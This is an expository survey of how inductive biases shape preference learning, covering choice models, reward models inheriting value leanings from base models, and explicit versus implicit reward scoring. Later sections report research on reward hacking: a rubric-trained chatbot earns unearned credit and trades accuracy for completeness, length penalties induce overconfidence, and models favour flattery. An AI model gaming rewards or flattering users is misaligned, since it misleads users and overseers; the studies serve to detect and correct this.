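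Cousins and colleagues want models that reproduce how people decide as well as what they choose. They studied decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. In earlier interviews, people had said they used simple rules to make these decisions. Some cared only whether a patient had any dependents, not how many, and some counted the features that favoured each patient.

Their model has two stages. It first converts each feature into a contribution to the decision, for example by ignoring it, applying a threshold or giving less credit for each additional unit. It then combines the contributions and compares the patients. They derive this structure from five axioms:

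1. The order in which the patients appear makes no difference.
2. The chance of choosing A over C follows from the chances of choosing A over B and B over C.
3. For any patient and any probability strictly between 0 and 1, there is another possible patient against whom the first would be chosen with that probability.
4. The effect of changing two features together follows from the effects of changing each separately.
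5. A weaker alternative to the fourth axiom requires this only for features outside a chosen set, whose values may alter how the person treats the others.

The first three axioms imply a single score for each patient, as in the Bradley–Terry model or a variant with a different S-shaped function. Adding the fourth axiom makes the score a sum of separate contributions, one from each feature. Under the fifth axiom, the size of a contribution can depend on another feature. The additive café learner is the special case in which every contribution is a fixed weight times the feature's value.

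The researchers fitted a separate model to each of 55 people in two studies, and to five simulated people who followed rules like those in the interviews. In each case they held back 30% of the choices for testing.

| Model | Study 1 (15 people) | Study 2 (40 people) | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
| Fixed weights (logistic regression) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
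| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The two-stage model predicts real people's choices hardly more accurately than fixed weights do, but it reveals more about how they decide. One participant treated any number of dependents above zero almost alike, and considered the years of life a transplant would add only if the patient had no dependents. The two-stage model showed both patterns and predicted 78% of this person's choices, while the model with fixed weights predicted 76% and showed neither pattern.

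Models with similar accuracy can still disagree greatly about unusual cases. If most patients in the data have between zero and two dependents, a model with fixed weights may predict this participant's choices well. But it would give a patient with six dependents six times the credit of a patient with one, while the participant would see little difference between them. A hospital using the model would discover this disagreement only when such a patient arrived.

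The two-stage model has its own hard restrictions, and they exclude one of the rules that people reported. Consider someone who counts which patient is ahead on more features:

| Patient | Dependents | Years of life gained | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 10 | 6 |

This person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, each by two features to one. Giving each option a single score cannot produce that cycle. Counting features does fit the model if the person first reduces each feature to yes or no. One of the simulated people followed a partly similar rule, which gave a point to whichever patient would gain more years. The two-stage model still predicted 76% of that person's choices, compared with 74% for fixed weights, so the misspecification did little to reduce accuracy in that case.

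Cousins and colleagues say that their axioms describe an ideal process that people would prefer to follow, and acknowledge that actual choices depart from it. They ask whether a system that excludes those departures matches people's real decision-making or an idealised version of it. They consider prediction enough for some purposes, such as online recommendations, but argue that in medicine or criminal sentencing, people expect a system to justify its decisions as a person would. They leave the question of whether users would understand and trust these models to future studies.

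### Predicting mistakes

All these studies score models on the choices people made, so a model gains accuracy by reproducing errors that people would reject. Adding probability weighting to expected utility raised completeness on the lotteries from 0.18 to 0.95, but the score doesn't show whether the weighting reflects people's preferences or a misjudgment of the odds. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that observing more choices wouldn't settle this.

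The answer affects what a helpful system should do. Suppose the system predicts that someone values a 95% chance of 20 francs at 15.16 francs, and sells the lottery on their behalf for 16. The sale benefits them if they value certainty that highly, but if they underestimated a 95% chance, they have given up an average of 3 francs with no benefit in return. In the second case, expected utility may describe their preferences better than prospect theory does, even though expected utility has much lower completeness.

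The same doubt applies to the Moral Machine. A model may correctly predict that people will sacrifice someone for crossing illegally, though some of those people might reject that principle if they saw it written down. Cousins and colleagues come closest to addressing the problem, because a person can inspect the rules their model has learned and object to them. But they too count a prediction as accurate if it matches a person's choice, whether or not the person would stand by that choice.

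## What a reward model inherits from its language model

Bourgin and colleagues trained their network to reproduce a psychological theory before training it on human choices, so they knew which bias it started with. Companies that build reward models also begin with a trained network, usually a language model trained to predict large amounts of text. This base model gives the reward model a bias, but nobody wrote that bias down or chose it to match what people want.

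### From predicting text to scoring it

At each point in a text, a language model computes a long list of numbers that represents what it has read so far. Its last layer turns this list into a probability for every possible next token. To make a reward model, developers usually add a layer that outputs a single number instead, and take the score at the final token of the response, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes:

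r(x, y) = w · h(x, y)

Here h is the list of numbers the base model produces for prompt x and response y, and w is a list of weights, one for each number. Only w starts untrained. Developers then train w, and usually the base model too, on annotators' comparisons using the Bradley–Terry loss.

Suppose for simplicity that only w changes. One training step on one comparison then changes the score of any response y by

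α × (1 − p) × (h(chosen) − h(rejected)) · h(y)

where α sets the size of the step and p is the probability that the reward model already gave to the annotator's choice. So what a comparison teaches about other responses depends on how the base model represents them.

For example, suppose an annotator prefers an answer that admits a mistake to one that hides it, and the base model represents these answers as (1, 0) and (0, 1). Let α = 1 and p = ½. The annotator never sees a third answer, "I don't know", but training on the first two still changes its score. The score rises by 0.4 if the base model represents the third answer as (0.9, 0.1), and falls by 0.4 with another base model that represents it as (0.1, 0.9).

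If developers freeze the base model, its representation is a hard restriction, because the reward can only be a weighted sum of the numbers in h. If they train the base model too, the reward model can learn far more reward functions, and the starting weights act as a soft bias. Training changes the weights only where this helps to fit the comparisons, so the reward model tends to keep its original groupings on matters that the comparisons hardly cover.

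### Grouping actions as people do

A good starting representation lets a learner learn a lot from a few judgments. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) describes a robot assistant that is penalized for stealing candy. The robot should conclude that stealing other things is wrong too, without trying each one.

The study used 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office. People rated how moral each action was, from 0 to 100, and how similar the actions were to one another. Twenty language models, including GPT-4o and some much older and simpler ones, provided their own similarities. A simple learning program then used one model's similarities at a time. It practised on 25 of the actions for 1,000 steps. At each step, it chose from ten actions, received a reward close to the human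 rating and updated its estimates. It then chose among the other 25 actions without further feedback.

The more closely a model's similarities matched people's, the better the learner's choices were in both phases, and the fewer actions it took that people had rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues repeated the test with ten values, including honesty and fairness, and the pattern held for nearly all of them. The exception was the difficulty of an action, where human-like similarities gave no significant advantage on new actions. They suspect this is because difficulty depends so much on who is acting. Human-like similarities were also not the best choice when the reward was the number of characters in the description.

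A formula from their analysis shows which errors matter most. Suppose the learner knows the ratings y₁ and y₂ of two actions, on a scale where 0 is neutral, and a new action is equally similar to both:

predicted rating = s × (y₁ + y₂) / (1 + t)

where s is the new action's similarity to each known one, and t is the similarity of the known actions to each other. If two kinds of theft are each rated −1, with s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the learner predicts −0.8 for a third kind. Underestimating s by 0.3 changes the prediction to −0.4, while underestimating t by 0.3 changes it only to −1.0. In the experiments, too, mistakes about how new actions resembled old ones did more harm than mistakes among the old ones.

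Wynn and colleagues also ran more than 2,300 simulations in which they corrupted perfect similarities by varying amounts. With enough corruption, the learner did worse than one that used no similarities. The human ratings came from English speakers in the United States, and averaging them removed individual differences, so the experiments don't show how well the approach works for people with unusual values.

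### Reward models with few human labels

More recent work suggests that pretraining can replace many human labels. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) trained reward models on labels the language model had produced itself. It tested them on RewardBench, a public benchmark that measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses a higher score. When human labels were scarce, this method beat training on human labels by a large margin. Compared with training on thousands of human labels, it was still slightly better for Claude 3.5 Haiku but worse on average for the stronger Claude 4 Sonnet.

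*Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trains a linear layer on top of a frozen model of images and text, without human preferences. It builds on a result by Fan and colleagues, who trained a text reward model by treating the real continuation of a web text as the chosen response and the continuations of other texts as rejected ones. Annotators haven't become redundant, though. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gave a reward model its own pretraining stage, but still fine-tuned it on 150,000 examples, each with three responses that people had ranked.

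If a reward model does well on a benchmark without being trained on human labels, much of its standard of quality must come from the text its language model was trained on. This standard reduces the labeling needed if it matches the annotators' preferences, but otherwise their comparisons have to overcome it.

### Scoring every word

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, found a way to look for such inherited preferences. They gave a reward model the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in its vocabulary as the answer. This takes about 128,000 scores for a model based on Meta's Llama 3 and 256,000 for one based on Google's Gemma 2. Because the search covers every token, it can't miss a high-scoring one, as sampling could.

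One study tested ten publicly released reward models, nine of them from the top twenty on RewardBench. One developer had used the same preference data to build reward models on both Gemma and Llama. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while the Llama version scored "freedom" highest.

The ten models differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish how much of this comes from the base model. On its own, the choice of base model explained 27% of the variation in how similarly pairs of reward models ranked the tokens. Most of this effect disappeared once the analysis included each model's position on RewardBench. But the three highest-ranked models were all based on the largest Gemma, so the effects of base model and RewardBench position are hard to separate.

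In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) therefore ran a larger study using a dictionary from psychology. It sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("freedom", "success"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("love", "friends"). They prompted the same ten models for the best thing in 27 phrasings and the worst thing in another 27. They compared ranks because different reward models score on different scales.

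On the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed on the question about the worst thing, which suggests that the models don't just score words higher for being common in their training text. The averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's d). If the distributions are bell-shaped, a random draw from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time.

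| Average number among the ten top-scoring tokens | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
|---|---|---|
| Communion words | 5 | 3.67 |
| Agency words | 0 | 2.33 |

The Llama-based models thus leaned towards agency only by comparison, and still had more communion words at the top.

The results for a second dictionary of moral terms are harder to interpret. As answers to the positive questions, Gemma-based models ranked words about care, loyalty and sanctity higher, while Llama-based models ranked words about authority and fairness higher. If these differences reflected values, they should have reversed for questions about the worst thing, but only the difference for care clearly did. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the difference went the same way for both kinds of question, so it may have more to do with how highly each model ranks those words regardless of the question.

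### Reading a reward from two language models

If the difference comes from the base models, it should be visible in them before reward model training. Christian and colleagues looked at the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave to agency and communion nouns as answers to the same questions. They found the same pattern in both the instruction-tuned and the purely pretrained versions.

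They also expressed the difference between two language models as a reward. When a company trains a chatbot with the usual penalty for moving away from its starting model, at a strength of 1, the best solution gives each response

new probability = old probability × exp(reward) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Rearranging this gives

reward = log(new probability) − log(old probability) + constant

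The equation works for almost any pair of language models, including two that different companies trained separately. With Gemma as the old model and Llama as the new one, it gives the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama.

The raw difference has a practical flaw, which these invented probabilities illustrate:

| Token | Gemma | Llama | Difference in logs | Weighted difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
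| Freedom | 5% | 50% | 2.30 | 0.63 |
| Love | 60% | 10% | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Fragment of code | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁸ | 9.21 | Almost 0 |

The fragment of code ranks first, although neither model would ever produce it. Christian and colleagues therefore multiply each difference by the average of the two probabilities. To test this measure, they trained a version of Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". The measure ranked all ten words highest when the prompts had the same format as in training.

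With the real models, "Freedom" scored highest of more than 85,000 shared tokens, and "Love" scored lowest apart from a formatting symbol. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion). The gap was generally larger for larger models. That may partly be because larger models concentrate their answers on fewer words, which increases this measure even if their preferences are the same.

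A purely pretrained model's probabilities need careful interpretation. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) asked three such models multiple-choice questions about values. They picked the first option at least 94.9% of the time on every set of questions, so the paper excluded their answers from its analysis. Christian and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the probabilities of words rather than of numbered options. But a high probability for "love" may only mean that people often write it in answer to such questions.

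### Training on the same comparisons

The released reward models differed in their training data and methods, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the instruction-following versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same comparisons and settings for both. With 77,000 comparisons from the Skywork dataset, the gap between the two reward models was widest at the start. It narrowed for about the first third of training, then stopped narrowing and never closed.

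Each model's scores moved towards the other's. The Gemma-based model raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based model raised its scores for "families" and "compromises" and lowered its score for "accuracy".

To find out whether more data would close the gap, they trained further pairs on 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from a different dataset. The source of the data made little difference, but the amount did:

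| Base models | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Persists |
| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Much reduced |
| Llama and Qwen | 106,000 | Persists |
| Llama and Gemma, trained by another group | More than 630,000 | Large |

Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, leaned even more towards communion than Gemma did, and its lean didn't shrink at all during training on Skywork. The last row isn't a fair test of the amount of data, because the developers of that model used a method that preserves the base model's ability to write text, and this may also have preserved its leanings.

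The gap may stop narrowing partly because the factor 1 − p in the formula for a training step shrinks as the model learns to predict the annotators' choices. Once the model gives a choice a 99% probability, that comparison changes the scores only a fiftieth as much as it did at 50%. Also, few comparisons of chatbot responses have much to do with love or freedom. If one in a thousand did, only 100 out of 100,000 comparisons could correct the inherited lean.

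The figure of 100,000 comparisons comes from two small models and one psychological distinction, so it doesn't establish a general threshold. Training also used LoRA, which leaves the original weights in place and learns a compact correction to them. Retraining all the weights might weaken the base model's influence. And because the runs began with instruction-following models, which had already been trained beyond pretraining, the results don't show how much of the gap came from pretraining alone.

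### Honest and polite chatbots

One-word answers are also a narrow sample of what reward models score. In 2025, Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring sequences of several tokens and found similar patterns. But this search can't check every sequence, and they reported no systematic comparison of base models. They tested reward models, not the chatbots that companies train with them.

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots directly, using a situation in which honesty and kindness conflict, such as telling someone what you thought of their cake. The chatbot is told how many stars out of five the speaker would give the cake, then picks one of eight phrases. People who want to be both honest and kind about a terrible cake tend to choose an indirect phrase such as "not amazing".

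To interpret the choices, Murthy and colleagues fitted a model from research on human politeness:

value of a phrase = a × information + b × kindness + c × self-presentation

Information is how well the phrase lets a listener work out the true rating. Kindness is how good a rating the phrase suggests. Self-presentation is how well it conveys the balance between honesty and kindness that the speaker wants to appear to strike. The probability of each phrase follows the Boltzmann formula.

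They trained chatbots using all eight combinations of two base models (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct), two preference datasets and two training methods. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. UltraFeedback led to more weight on information than HH-RLHF, which emphasises harmlessness. But the base model seemed to matter more than the dataset or the method. Qwen put more weight on information than Llama throughout, and training on the same data didn't make their overall profiles converge.

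When the chatbots learned from a separate reward model, however, all four ended up favoring responses that project a similar balance between honesty and kindness. They all used the same reward model, which was based on Llama 3. The reward model's base model may therefore influence chatbots built on a different one, though this experiment had no second reward model for comparison. Each run also made only one pass through its preference data, so longer training might have brought the profiles closer together.

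Murthy and colleagues used longer scenarios and a different measure, and their results support the idea that base-model differences persist. But the results are also a reason not to describe a base model as warm or cold in general. Qwen leaned strongly towards communion as a reward model, but as a chatbot it put more weight than Llama on information and somewhat less on kindness. Caring about relationships isn't the same as telling white lies about a cake, and the two studies used different sizes of Qwen.

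### Which base model is closer to people?

These experiments do not show whether the inherited leanings are errors. If annotators also value communion, a Gemma-based reward model starts closer to their preferences and needs less data than a Llama-based one. The Llama and Gemma models moved towards each other, which suggests that the annotators' preferences lie between theirs, but this is less certain because Qwen did not move.

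The 2025 study compared reward models with people, using 1.8 million choices by visitors to EloEverything, a website that asks which of two things they rank higher. Its rank correlations imply that, ignoring ties, the average reward model put about 64% of pairs in the same order as the visitors, while two reward models agreed on about 78%. The visitors ranked "Universe" first, but the reward models ranked it 320th on average. The study didn't report these results by base model, and the visitors weren't the annotators whose preferences the reward models had learned.

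For a direct test, researchers could ask the annotators to choose between responses that differ mainly in agency and communion, and leave those choices out of training. The researchers could then measure how well reward models built on different base models predict the choices. If the reward models are trained on the same data, the base model whose reward model predicts better has the more useful bias, at least for those annotators.

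## How the form of a reward model and its corrections shape what it learns

Developers choose how to turn a reward model's output into a score, which faults to correct afterwards and, in some designs, which qualities can affect the score. Each choice adds an inductive bias to the unchosen leanings that the reward model inherits from its base model. Researchers have measured the effects of several of these choices in controlled training runs.

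### Two ways to read a score

The usual reward model computes its score from h, the numbers with which the base model represents the whole response. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, call this an explicit reward model. They compare it with an implicit one, which needs no extra layer. Its score is the difference in log-probability that Christian and colleagues used to compare Gemma with Llama, multiplied by a constant k:

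r(x, y) = k × [log(new probability of y) − log(old probability of y)]

The old probability comes from the starting model and the new one from the model being trained. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular way to train chatbots on comparisons without a separate reward model, relies on this equation. Any chatbot trained with DPO can therefore also score responses.

Explicit and implicit reward models can start from the same network and learn from the same comparisons with the same Bradley–Terry loss, but earlier studies found that implicit models were worse at picking the better of two responses. To find out why, Razin and colleagues examined how one training step changes the scores of responses outside the comparison. In an explicit model, the change depends on how the base model represents the responses, as in the earlier example of the answer "I don't know". In an implicit model,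 it also depends on the specific words in the responses.

Suppose a question has four possible one-word answers, and an annotator prefers "Yes" to "No":

| Answer | Starting probability | Change in implicit score |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 40% | +0.7 |
| Sure | 40% | −0.3 |
| No | 10% | −1.3 |
| Nope | 10% | −0.3 |

In suitable units, the training step adds 1 to the network's raw output for "Yes" and subtracts 1 from its raw output for "No". Because probabilities must add up to one, every answer's log-probability also falls by the average change, 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. "Sure" means the same as "Yes", but it loses as much as "Nope", so the implicit model learns nothing about which of the two is better. An explicit model would learn to score "Sure" above "Nope" if its base model represents "Sure" as similar to "Yes".

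Razin and colleagues prove that when responses are one token long and the representations stay fixed, the implicit reward model does no better than chance on pairs of responses that never appeared in the training data, however long it trains. With longer responses it can do worse than chance, because a training step can lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

This happened in a simple experiment where researchers wrote four replies that agreed with a statement and four that disagreed, then trained explicit and implicit reward models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of model ranked the original replies perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit models were right only about 2% of the time.

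They then trained both kinds on larger datasets, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. This time all the weights could change, including those that produce the representations.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | Paraphrases and translations | 66.5% | 60.2% |
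| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The explicit models did better with new wording, as the theory predicts. But when the subject changed from chat to maths and code, the implicit models did almost ten points better, which the theory doesn't explain. So a developer can't assume that the explicit form always generalises better.

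### Recognising an answer without being able to write it

Another proposed explanation was that implicit reward models have a harder task to learn, because raising a response's score also makes the underlying chatbot more likely to write it. If so, they should perform worse than explicit ones on tasks where writing a correct answer is harder than recognising one.

Razin and colleagues prove that an implicit model can learn to recognise correct answers without learning to write them. It can score every correct answer at least δ above every incorrect one while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/k). With k = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, that factor is about 148. A chatbot that initially produced one correct answer in a trillion attempts could then recognise correct answers reliably and still need almost seven billion attempts to write one.

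They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit every point once and return to the start. Checking a route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard. On new networks, the implicit models told valid routes from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit models, but they never produced a valid route. The difficulty of writing answers doesn't account for the gap in accuracy between the two kinds of reward model, though it may still affect how good a DPO-trained chatbot is.

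### Length, flattery and other known faults

Both kinds of reward model can learn to favour features that merely accompany good answers. Longer responses often contain more information, for example, so a reward model may learn to favour length itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) measured this bias along with biases towards list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user (sycophancy).

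For each feature, they had a language model rewrite 100 responses to contain more of it, then rewrite the results to remove it again. This way, both versions in each pair came from the model and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority's choice served as the standard.

The reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time, but people usually preferred the list too, and the models' choices differed from the majority's on only about 15% of these pairs. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed from the majority's on more than half of the pairs, which is worse than chance. Reward models chose the flattering version roughly as often as people did, but often in different pairs, so similar overall rates can hide a lot of disagreement. General-purpose chatbots acting as judges chose the flattering version about 75–85% of the time, compared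 with about 50% for people.

The training data may explain part of this. In a set of 2,500 comparisons used to train the reward models, annotators chose the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one response had any. A slight preference like this gives the reward model a cue that helps on average, which it may then rely on far more than people do. Across the rewritten pairs, having more of a feature correlated on average at +0.36 with the models' choices and −0.12 with people's.

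To correct these faults, Bharadwaj and colleagues added comparisons in which the response annotators had chosen was preferred to a version of the rejected response with more of the unwanted feature. This is a soft bias that the designer supplies as data. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, mostly because of large improvements on vagueness and jargon. But it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on flattery. Before the correction, the reward models had favoured lists about as often as people did, and flattery less often, so training them to avoid these features increased their disagreement with people. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed, so they did not reflect the improvements or the new errors.

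### When a correction moves the fault elsewhere

A correction can also fix the feature it targets but make the chatbot worse in another way. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama chatbot against a reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token in a response. They tested three penalty strengths, including zero, with four runs of each.

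| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the chatbot stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers to open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

With the length penalty, the chatbot gave shorter answers, as intended, but also became more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and a multiple-choice test would have considered the penalty a success. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy where they had started, which is good evidence that the penalty caused both changes. The experiment doesn't show that overconfidence lowered accuracy, since shorter answers may also leave less room for reasoning.

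A simplified version of their mathematical setting shows how the fault can move. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and that the features of the starting chatbot's responses follow a bell-shaped distribution. Suppose too that training finds the best solution under the usual penalty, of strength k, for moving away from the starting chatbot. Removing a weight a on length then has this effect:

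change in average confidence = −(a/k) × covariance of length and confidence

The covariance between length and confidence is calculated over the starting chatbot's responses. If its longer responses hedge more, the covariance is negative, and removing the reward for length makes the chatbot more confident even though the weight on confidence is unchanged. With a/k = 2, average confidence rises by 1 if the covariance is −0.5 and stays the same if it is zero. A benchmark of ready-made responses would give the same result in both cases because it doesn't use the starting chatbot.

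Lamparth and colleagues prove a general result of this kind. They keep the reward model, the correction, the true reward and the benchmark responses fixed, and vary only the starting chatbot. The outcome can be a clean success, a success that also shifts another unwanted feature, a substitution of one fault for another with no overall gain, or an overcorrection that lowers quality. No score computed from the benchmark responses can distinguish these outcomes, even one that uses the true reward. The proof shows that a benchmark alone can't certify a correction, but it constructs only one set of cases and doesn't imply that most corrections fail.

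They also prove that a tester can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the chatbot's responses after training with and without the correction. This follows almost directly from how they define the outcomes. The tester must be able to measure true quality and have a list of the unwanted features, and a fault that isn't on the list can still grow unnoticed.

Lamparth and colleagues found similar problems when they retested corrections published by other researchers. One method reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts together. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter responses, and three of those four had a stronger length bias than before. A survey of 30 published works on corrections found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution. Twelve did report better results from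 the trained chatbot, so many of these corrections may work well.

Which fault grows is also hard to predict. Among 14,375 responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, those that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest. In the training experiment, a length penalty didn't significantly change the measured rate of flattery, although this difference in length suggested that the penalty might encourage flattery.

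### Scoring by named criteria

Instead of removing unwanted features one at a time, a designer can list the wanted ones. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) sorts them into essential, important and optional items and common pitfalls. A language model, the verifier, checks each criterion, and the reward in Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

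reward = (weight of wanted properties present + weight of unwanted properties absent) / total weight

Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives 4 points for explaining what the drug does, 3 for listing side effects, 2 for advising the reader to see a doctor and 1 for not stating a wrong dose. A short, accurate answer that leaves out the side effects scores 7/10. A long answer that covers everything but gets the dose wrong scores 9/10.

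Reward models with weighted objectives work similarly, but use graded scores for qualities such as accuracy or helpfulness instead of yes-or-no checks. Both designs are hard restrictions, because no choice of weights can give different rewards to two responses that score the same on every listed criterion. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem on omitted attributes describes how strong optimisation can affect what is left off the list.

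This lets developers see which criteria a response met and change a weight they disagree with. It may also improve results. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) reports that, in one comparison, training on checklists extracted from each instruction was the only method that improved a chatbot on every benchmark. It also describes work in which combining rubrics for open questions with automatic checks for questions with definite answers did better than using either alone.

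Mahmoud and colleagues separated two ways rubric training can go wrong. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chatbot on medical and scientific questions, and used three stronger language models as a reference panel. With a weak verifier, the chatbot increasingly got credit it didn't deserve. Among the medical criteria that the verifier newly marked as met, the share that the whole panel rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. The most common error was to accept an answer that met only one of a criterion's two requirements. With a strong verifier, the share rejected stayed between 15% and 21%.

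Even with the strong verifier, the rubric itself left out too much. When the panel judged medical answers by the rubric, it preferred the trained chatbot to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three models judged the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original on 78.4%. Their ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what the chatbot had traded away:

| Quality | Change after training |
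|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on things an answer should contain, and less than 9% was on being correct or leaving something out. Listing facts that belong in an answer is much easier than listing every way it could mislead or ramble. On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by doctors, 76% of the weight was still on things to include. This pattern fits the decline in quality but doesn't prove its cause. No people took part in the overall comparisons. The panel agreed with human graders on individual criteria about as well as graders agree with each other, but we can't infer from this whether patients or doctors would prefer the original chatbot.

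The procedure for writing a rubric can also remove criteria that somebody cares about. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026), several language models each draft a checklist, and another prompt merges them, keeping only items that most drafts support. This filters out mistakes, but it also drops any quality that only one draft mentions, even if it matters a great deal to some users.

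*Rubric Dropout* (2026) tries to limit exploitation by randomly leaving out some criteria at each training step, so that the chatbot can't settle on one template that satisfies them all. This method can't add criteria that are missing from the rubric. *RubricArmor* (2026) tries to repair faulty rubrics before training starts, which comes closer to addressing the problem Mahmoud and colleagues found.

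### When the best answer depends on the person

A rubric or a correction still assumes a standard of quality, and people's standards differ. Most reward model benchmarks mark one response in each pair as better for everyone. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a test in which the right response depends on what the user asks for.

Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same basic request, which differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. Each response is the right answer to its own prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation to teenagers at a community workshop. Each prompt also has two paraphrases, so there are 12 prompts per item.

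The benchmark reports three scores:

1. Pairwise accuracy is how often the right response scores higher than a wrong one.
2. Best-of-four accuracy is how often the right response beats all three others.
3. Consistency is how often a reward model ranks all four responses in the same order for a prompt and its two paraphrases.

A reward model that ignored the prompt and always ranked the four responses in the same order would score exactly 50% on pairs and 25% on best-of-four, because each response is right for one prompt in four. It would also be perfectly consistent, so consistency means little unless the model is also accurate.

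| Reward model | Pairs | Best of four | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, explicit | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, as a verifier | 66.8% | 43.8% | 34.6% |

The best of the 24 reward models failed to find the right response about half the time. An explicit model with 8 billion parameters did as well as a general language model almost 30 times its size, and its rankings were much less sensitive to rephrasing. Zhou and Li also compared two models built on the same version of Llama. The explicit one scored 62.7% on pairs, while the DPO-trained one scored 55.4%, only a little better than a model that ignored the prompt.

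The test is easier than serving a real person in one important way, because each prompt makes the user's preference fairly clear. A reward model can pass by following instructions, without inferring anything from the user's past behavior. Language models wrote the prompts and responses, though the researchers checked a fifth of the items by hand. A high score would show that a reward model can adapt to stated wishes about style, but not that it can infer a particular user's unstated preferences or adapt to differences in values.

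### What benchmark accuracy can show

If a reward model does no better than chance on pairs that differ in something people clearly care about, it hasn't learned to score that quality as they do. High accuracy is harder to interpret, partly because accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, while training also depends on the size of the gap. For example, two reward models may both rank a pair correctly, one with a gap of 1 and the other with a gap of 10. If a chatbot starts out equally likely to give either response and k = 1, training with the first model makes it give the better response 73% of the time, while training with the second makes it do so almost always.

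The responses in a benchmark also differ from those a chatbot produces after training. Lamparth and colleagues cite a 2024 comparison in which the reward model with the highest RewardBench score produced the weakest chatbot.

A reward model can also make the right choice for a bad reason. Some reward models write a critique of both responses before giving a verdict, which makes their reasons easier to check. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, compared these critiques with human critiques of the same responses. Even for leading models, 20–30% of correct verdicts came with a flawed critique, such as one that complained about tone but missed a factual error. With only two options, a model can often be right by luck or by using a cue that won't work in other cases. Rewarding the models for critiques that matched people's main points, as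 well as for correct verdicts, improved both the critiques and the verdicts. However, another language model judged whether the critiques matched.

Finally, accuracy depends on whose choices the benchmark counts as correct. If, in every pair, 55% of people prefer the response marked as better, a reward model with 100% accuracy agrees with the average person only 55% of the time. As with anonymous training comparisons, the score doesn't show whether the other 45% are the same people in each pair.
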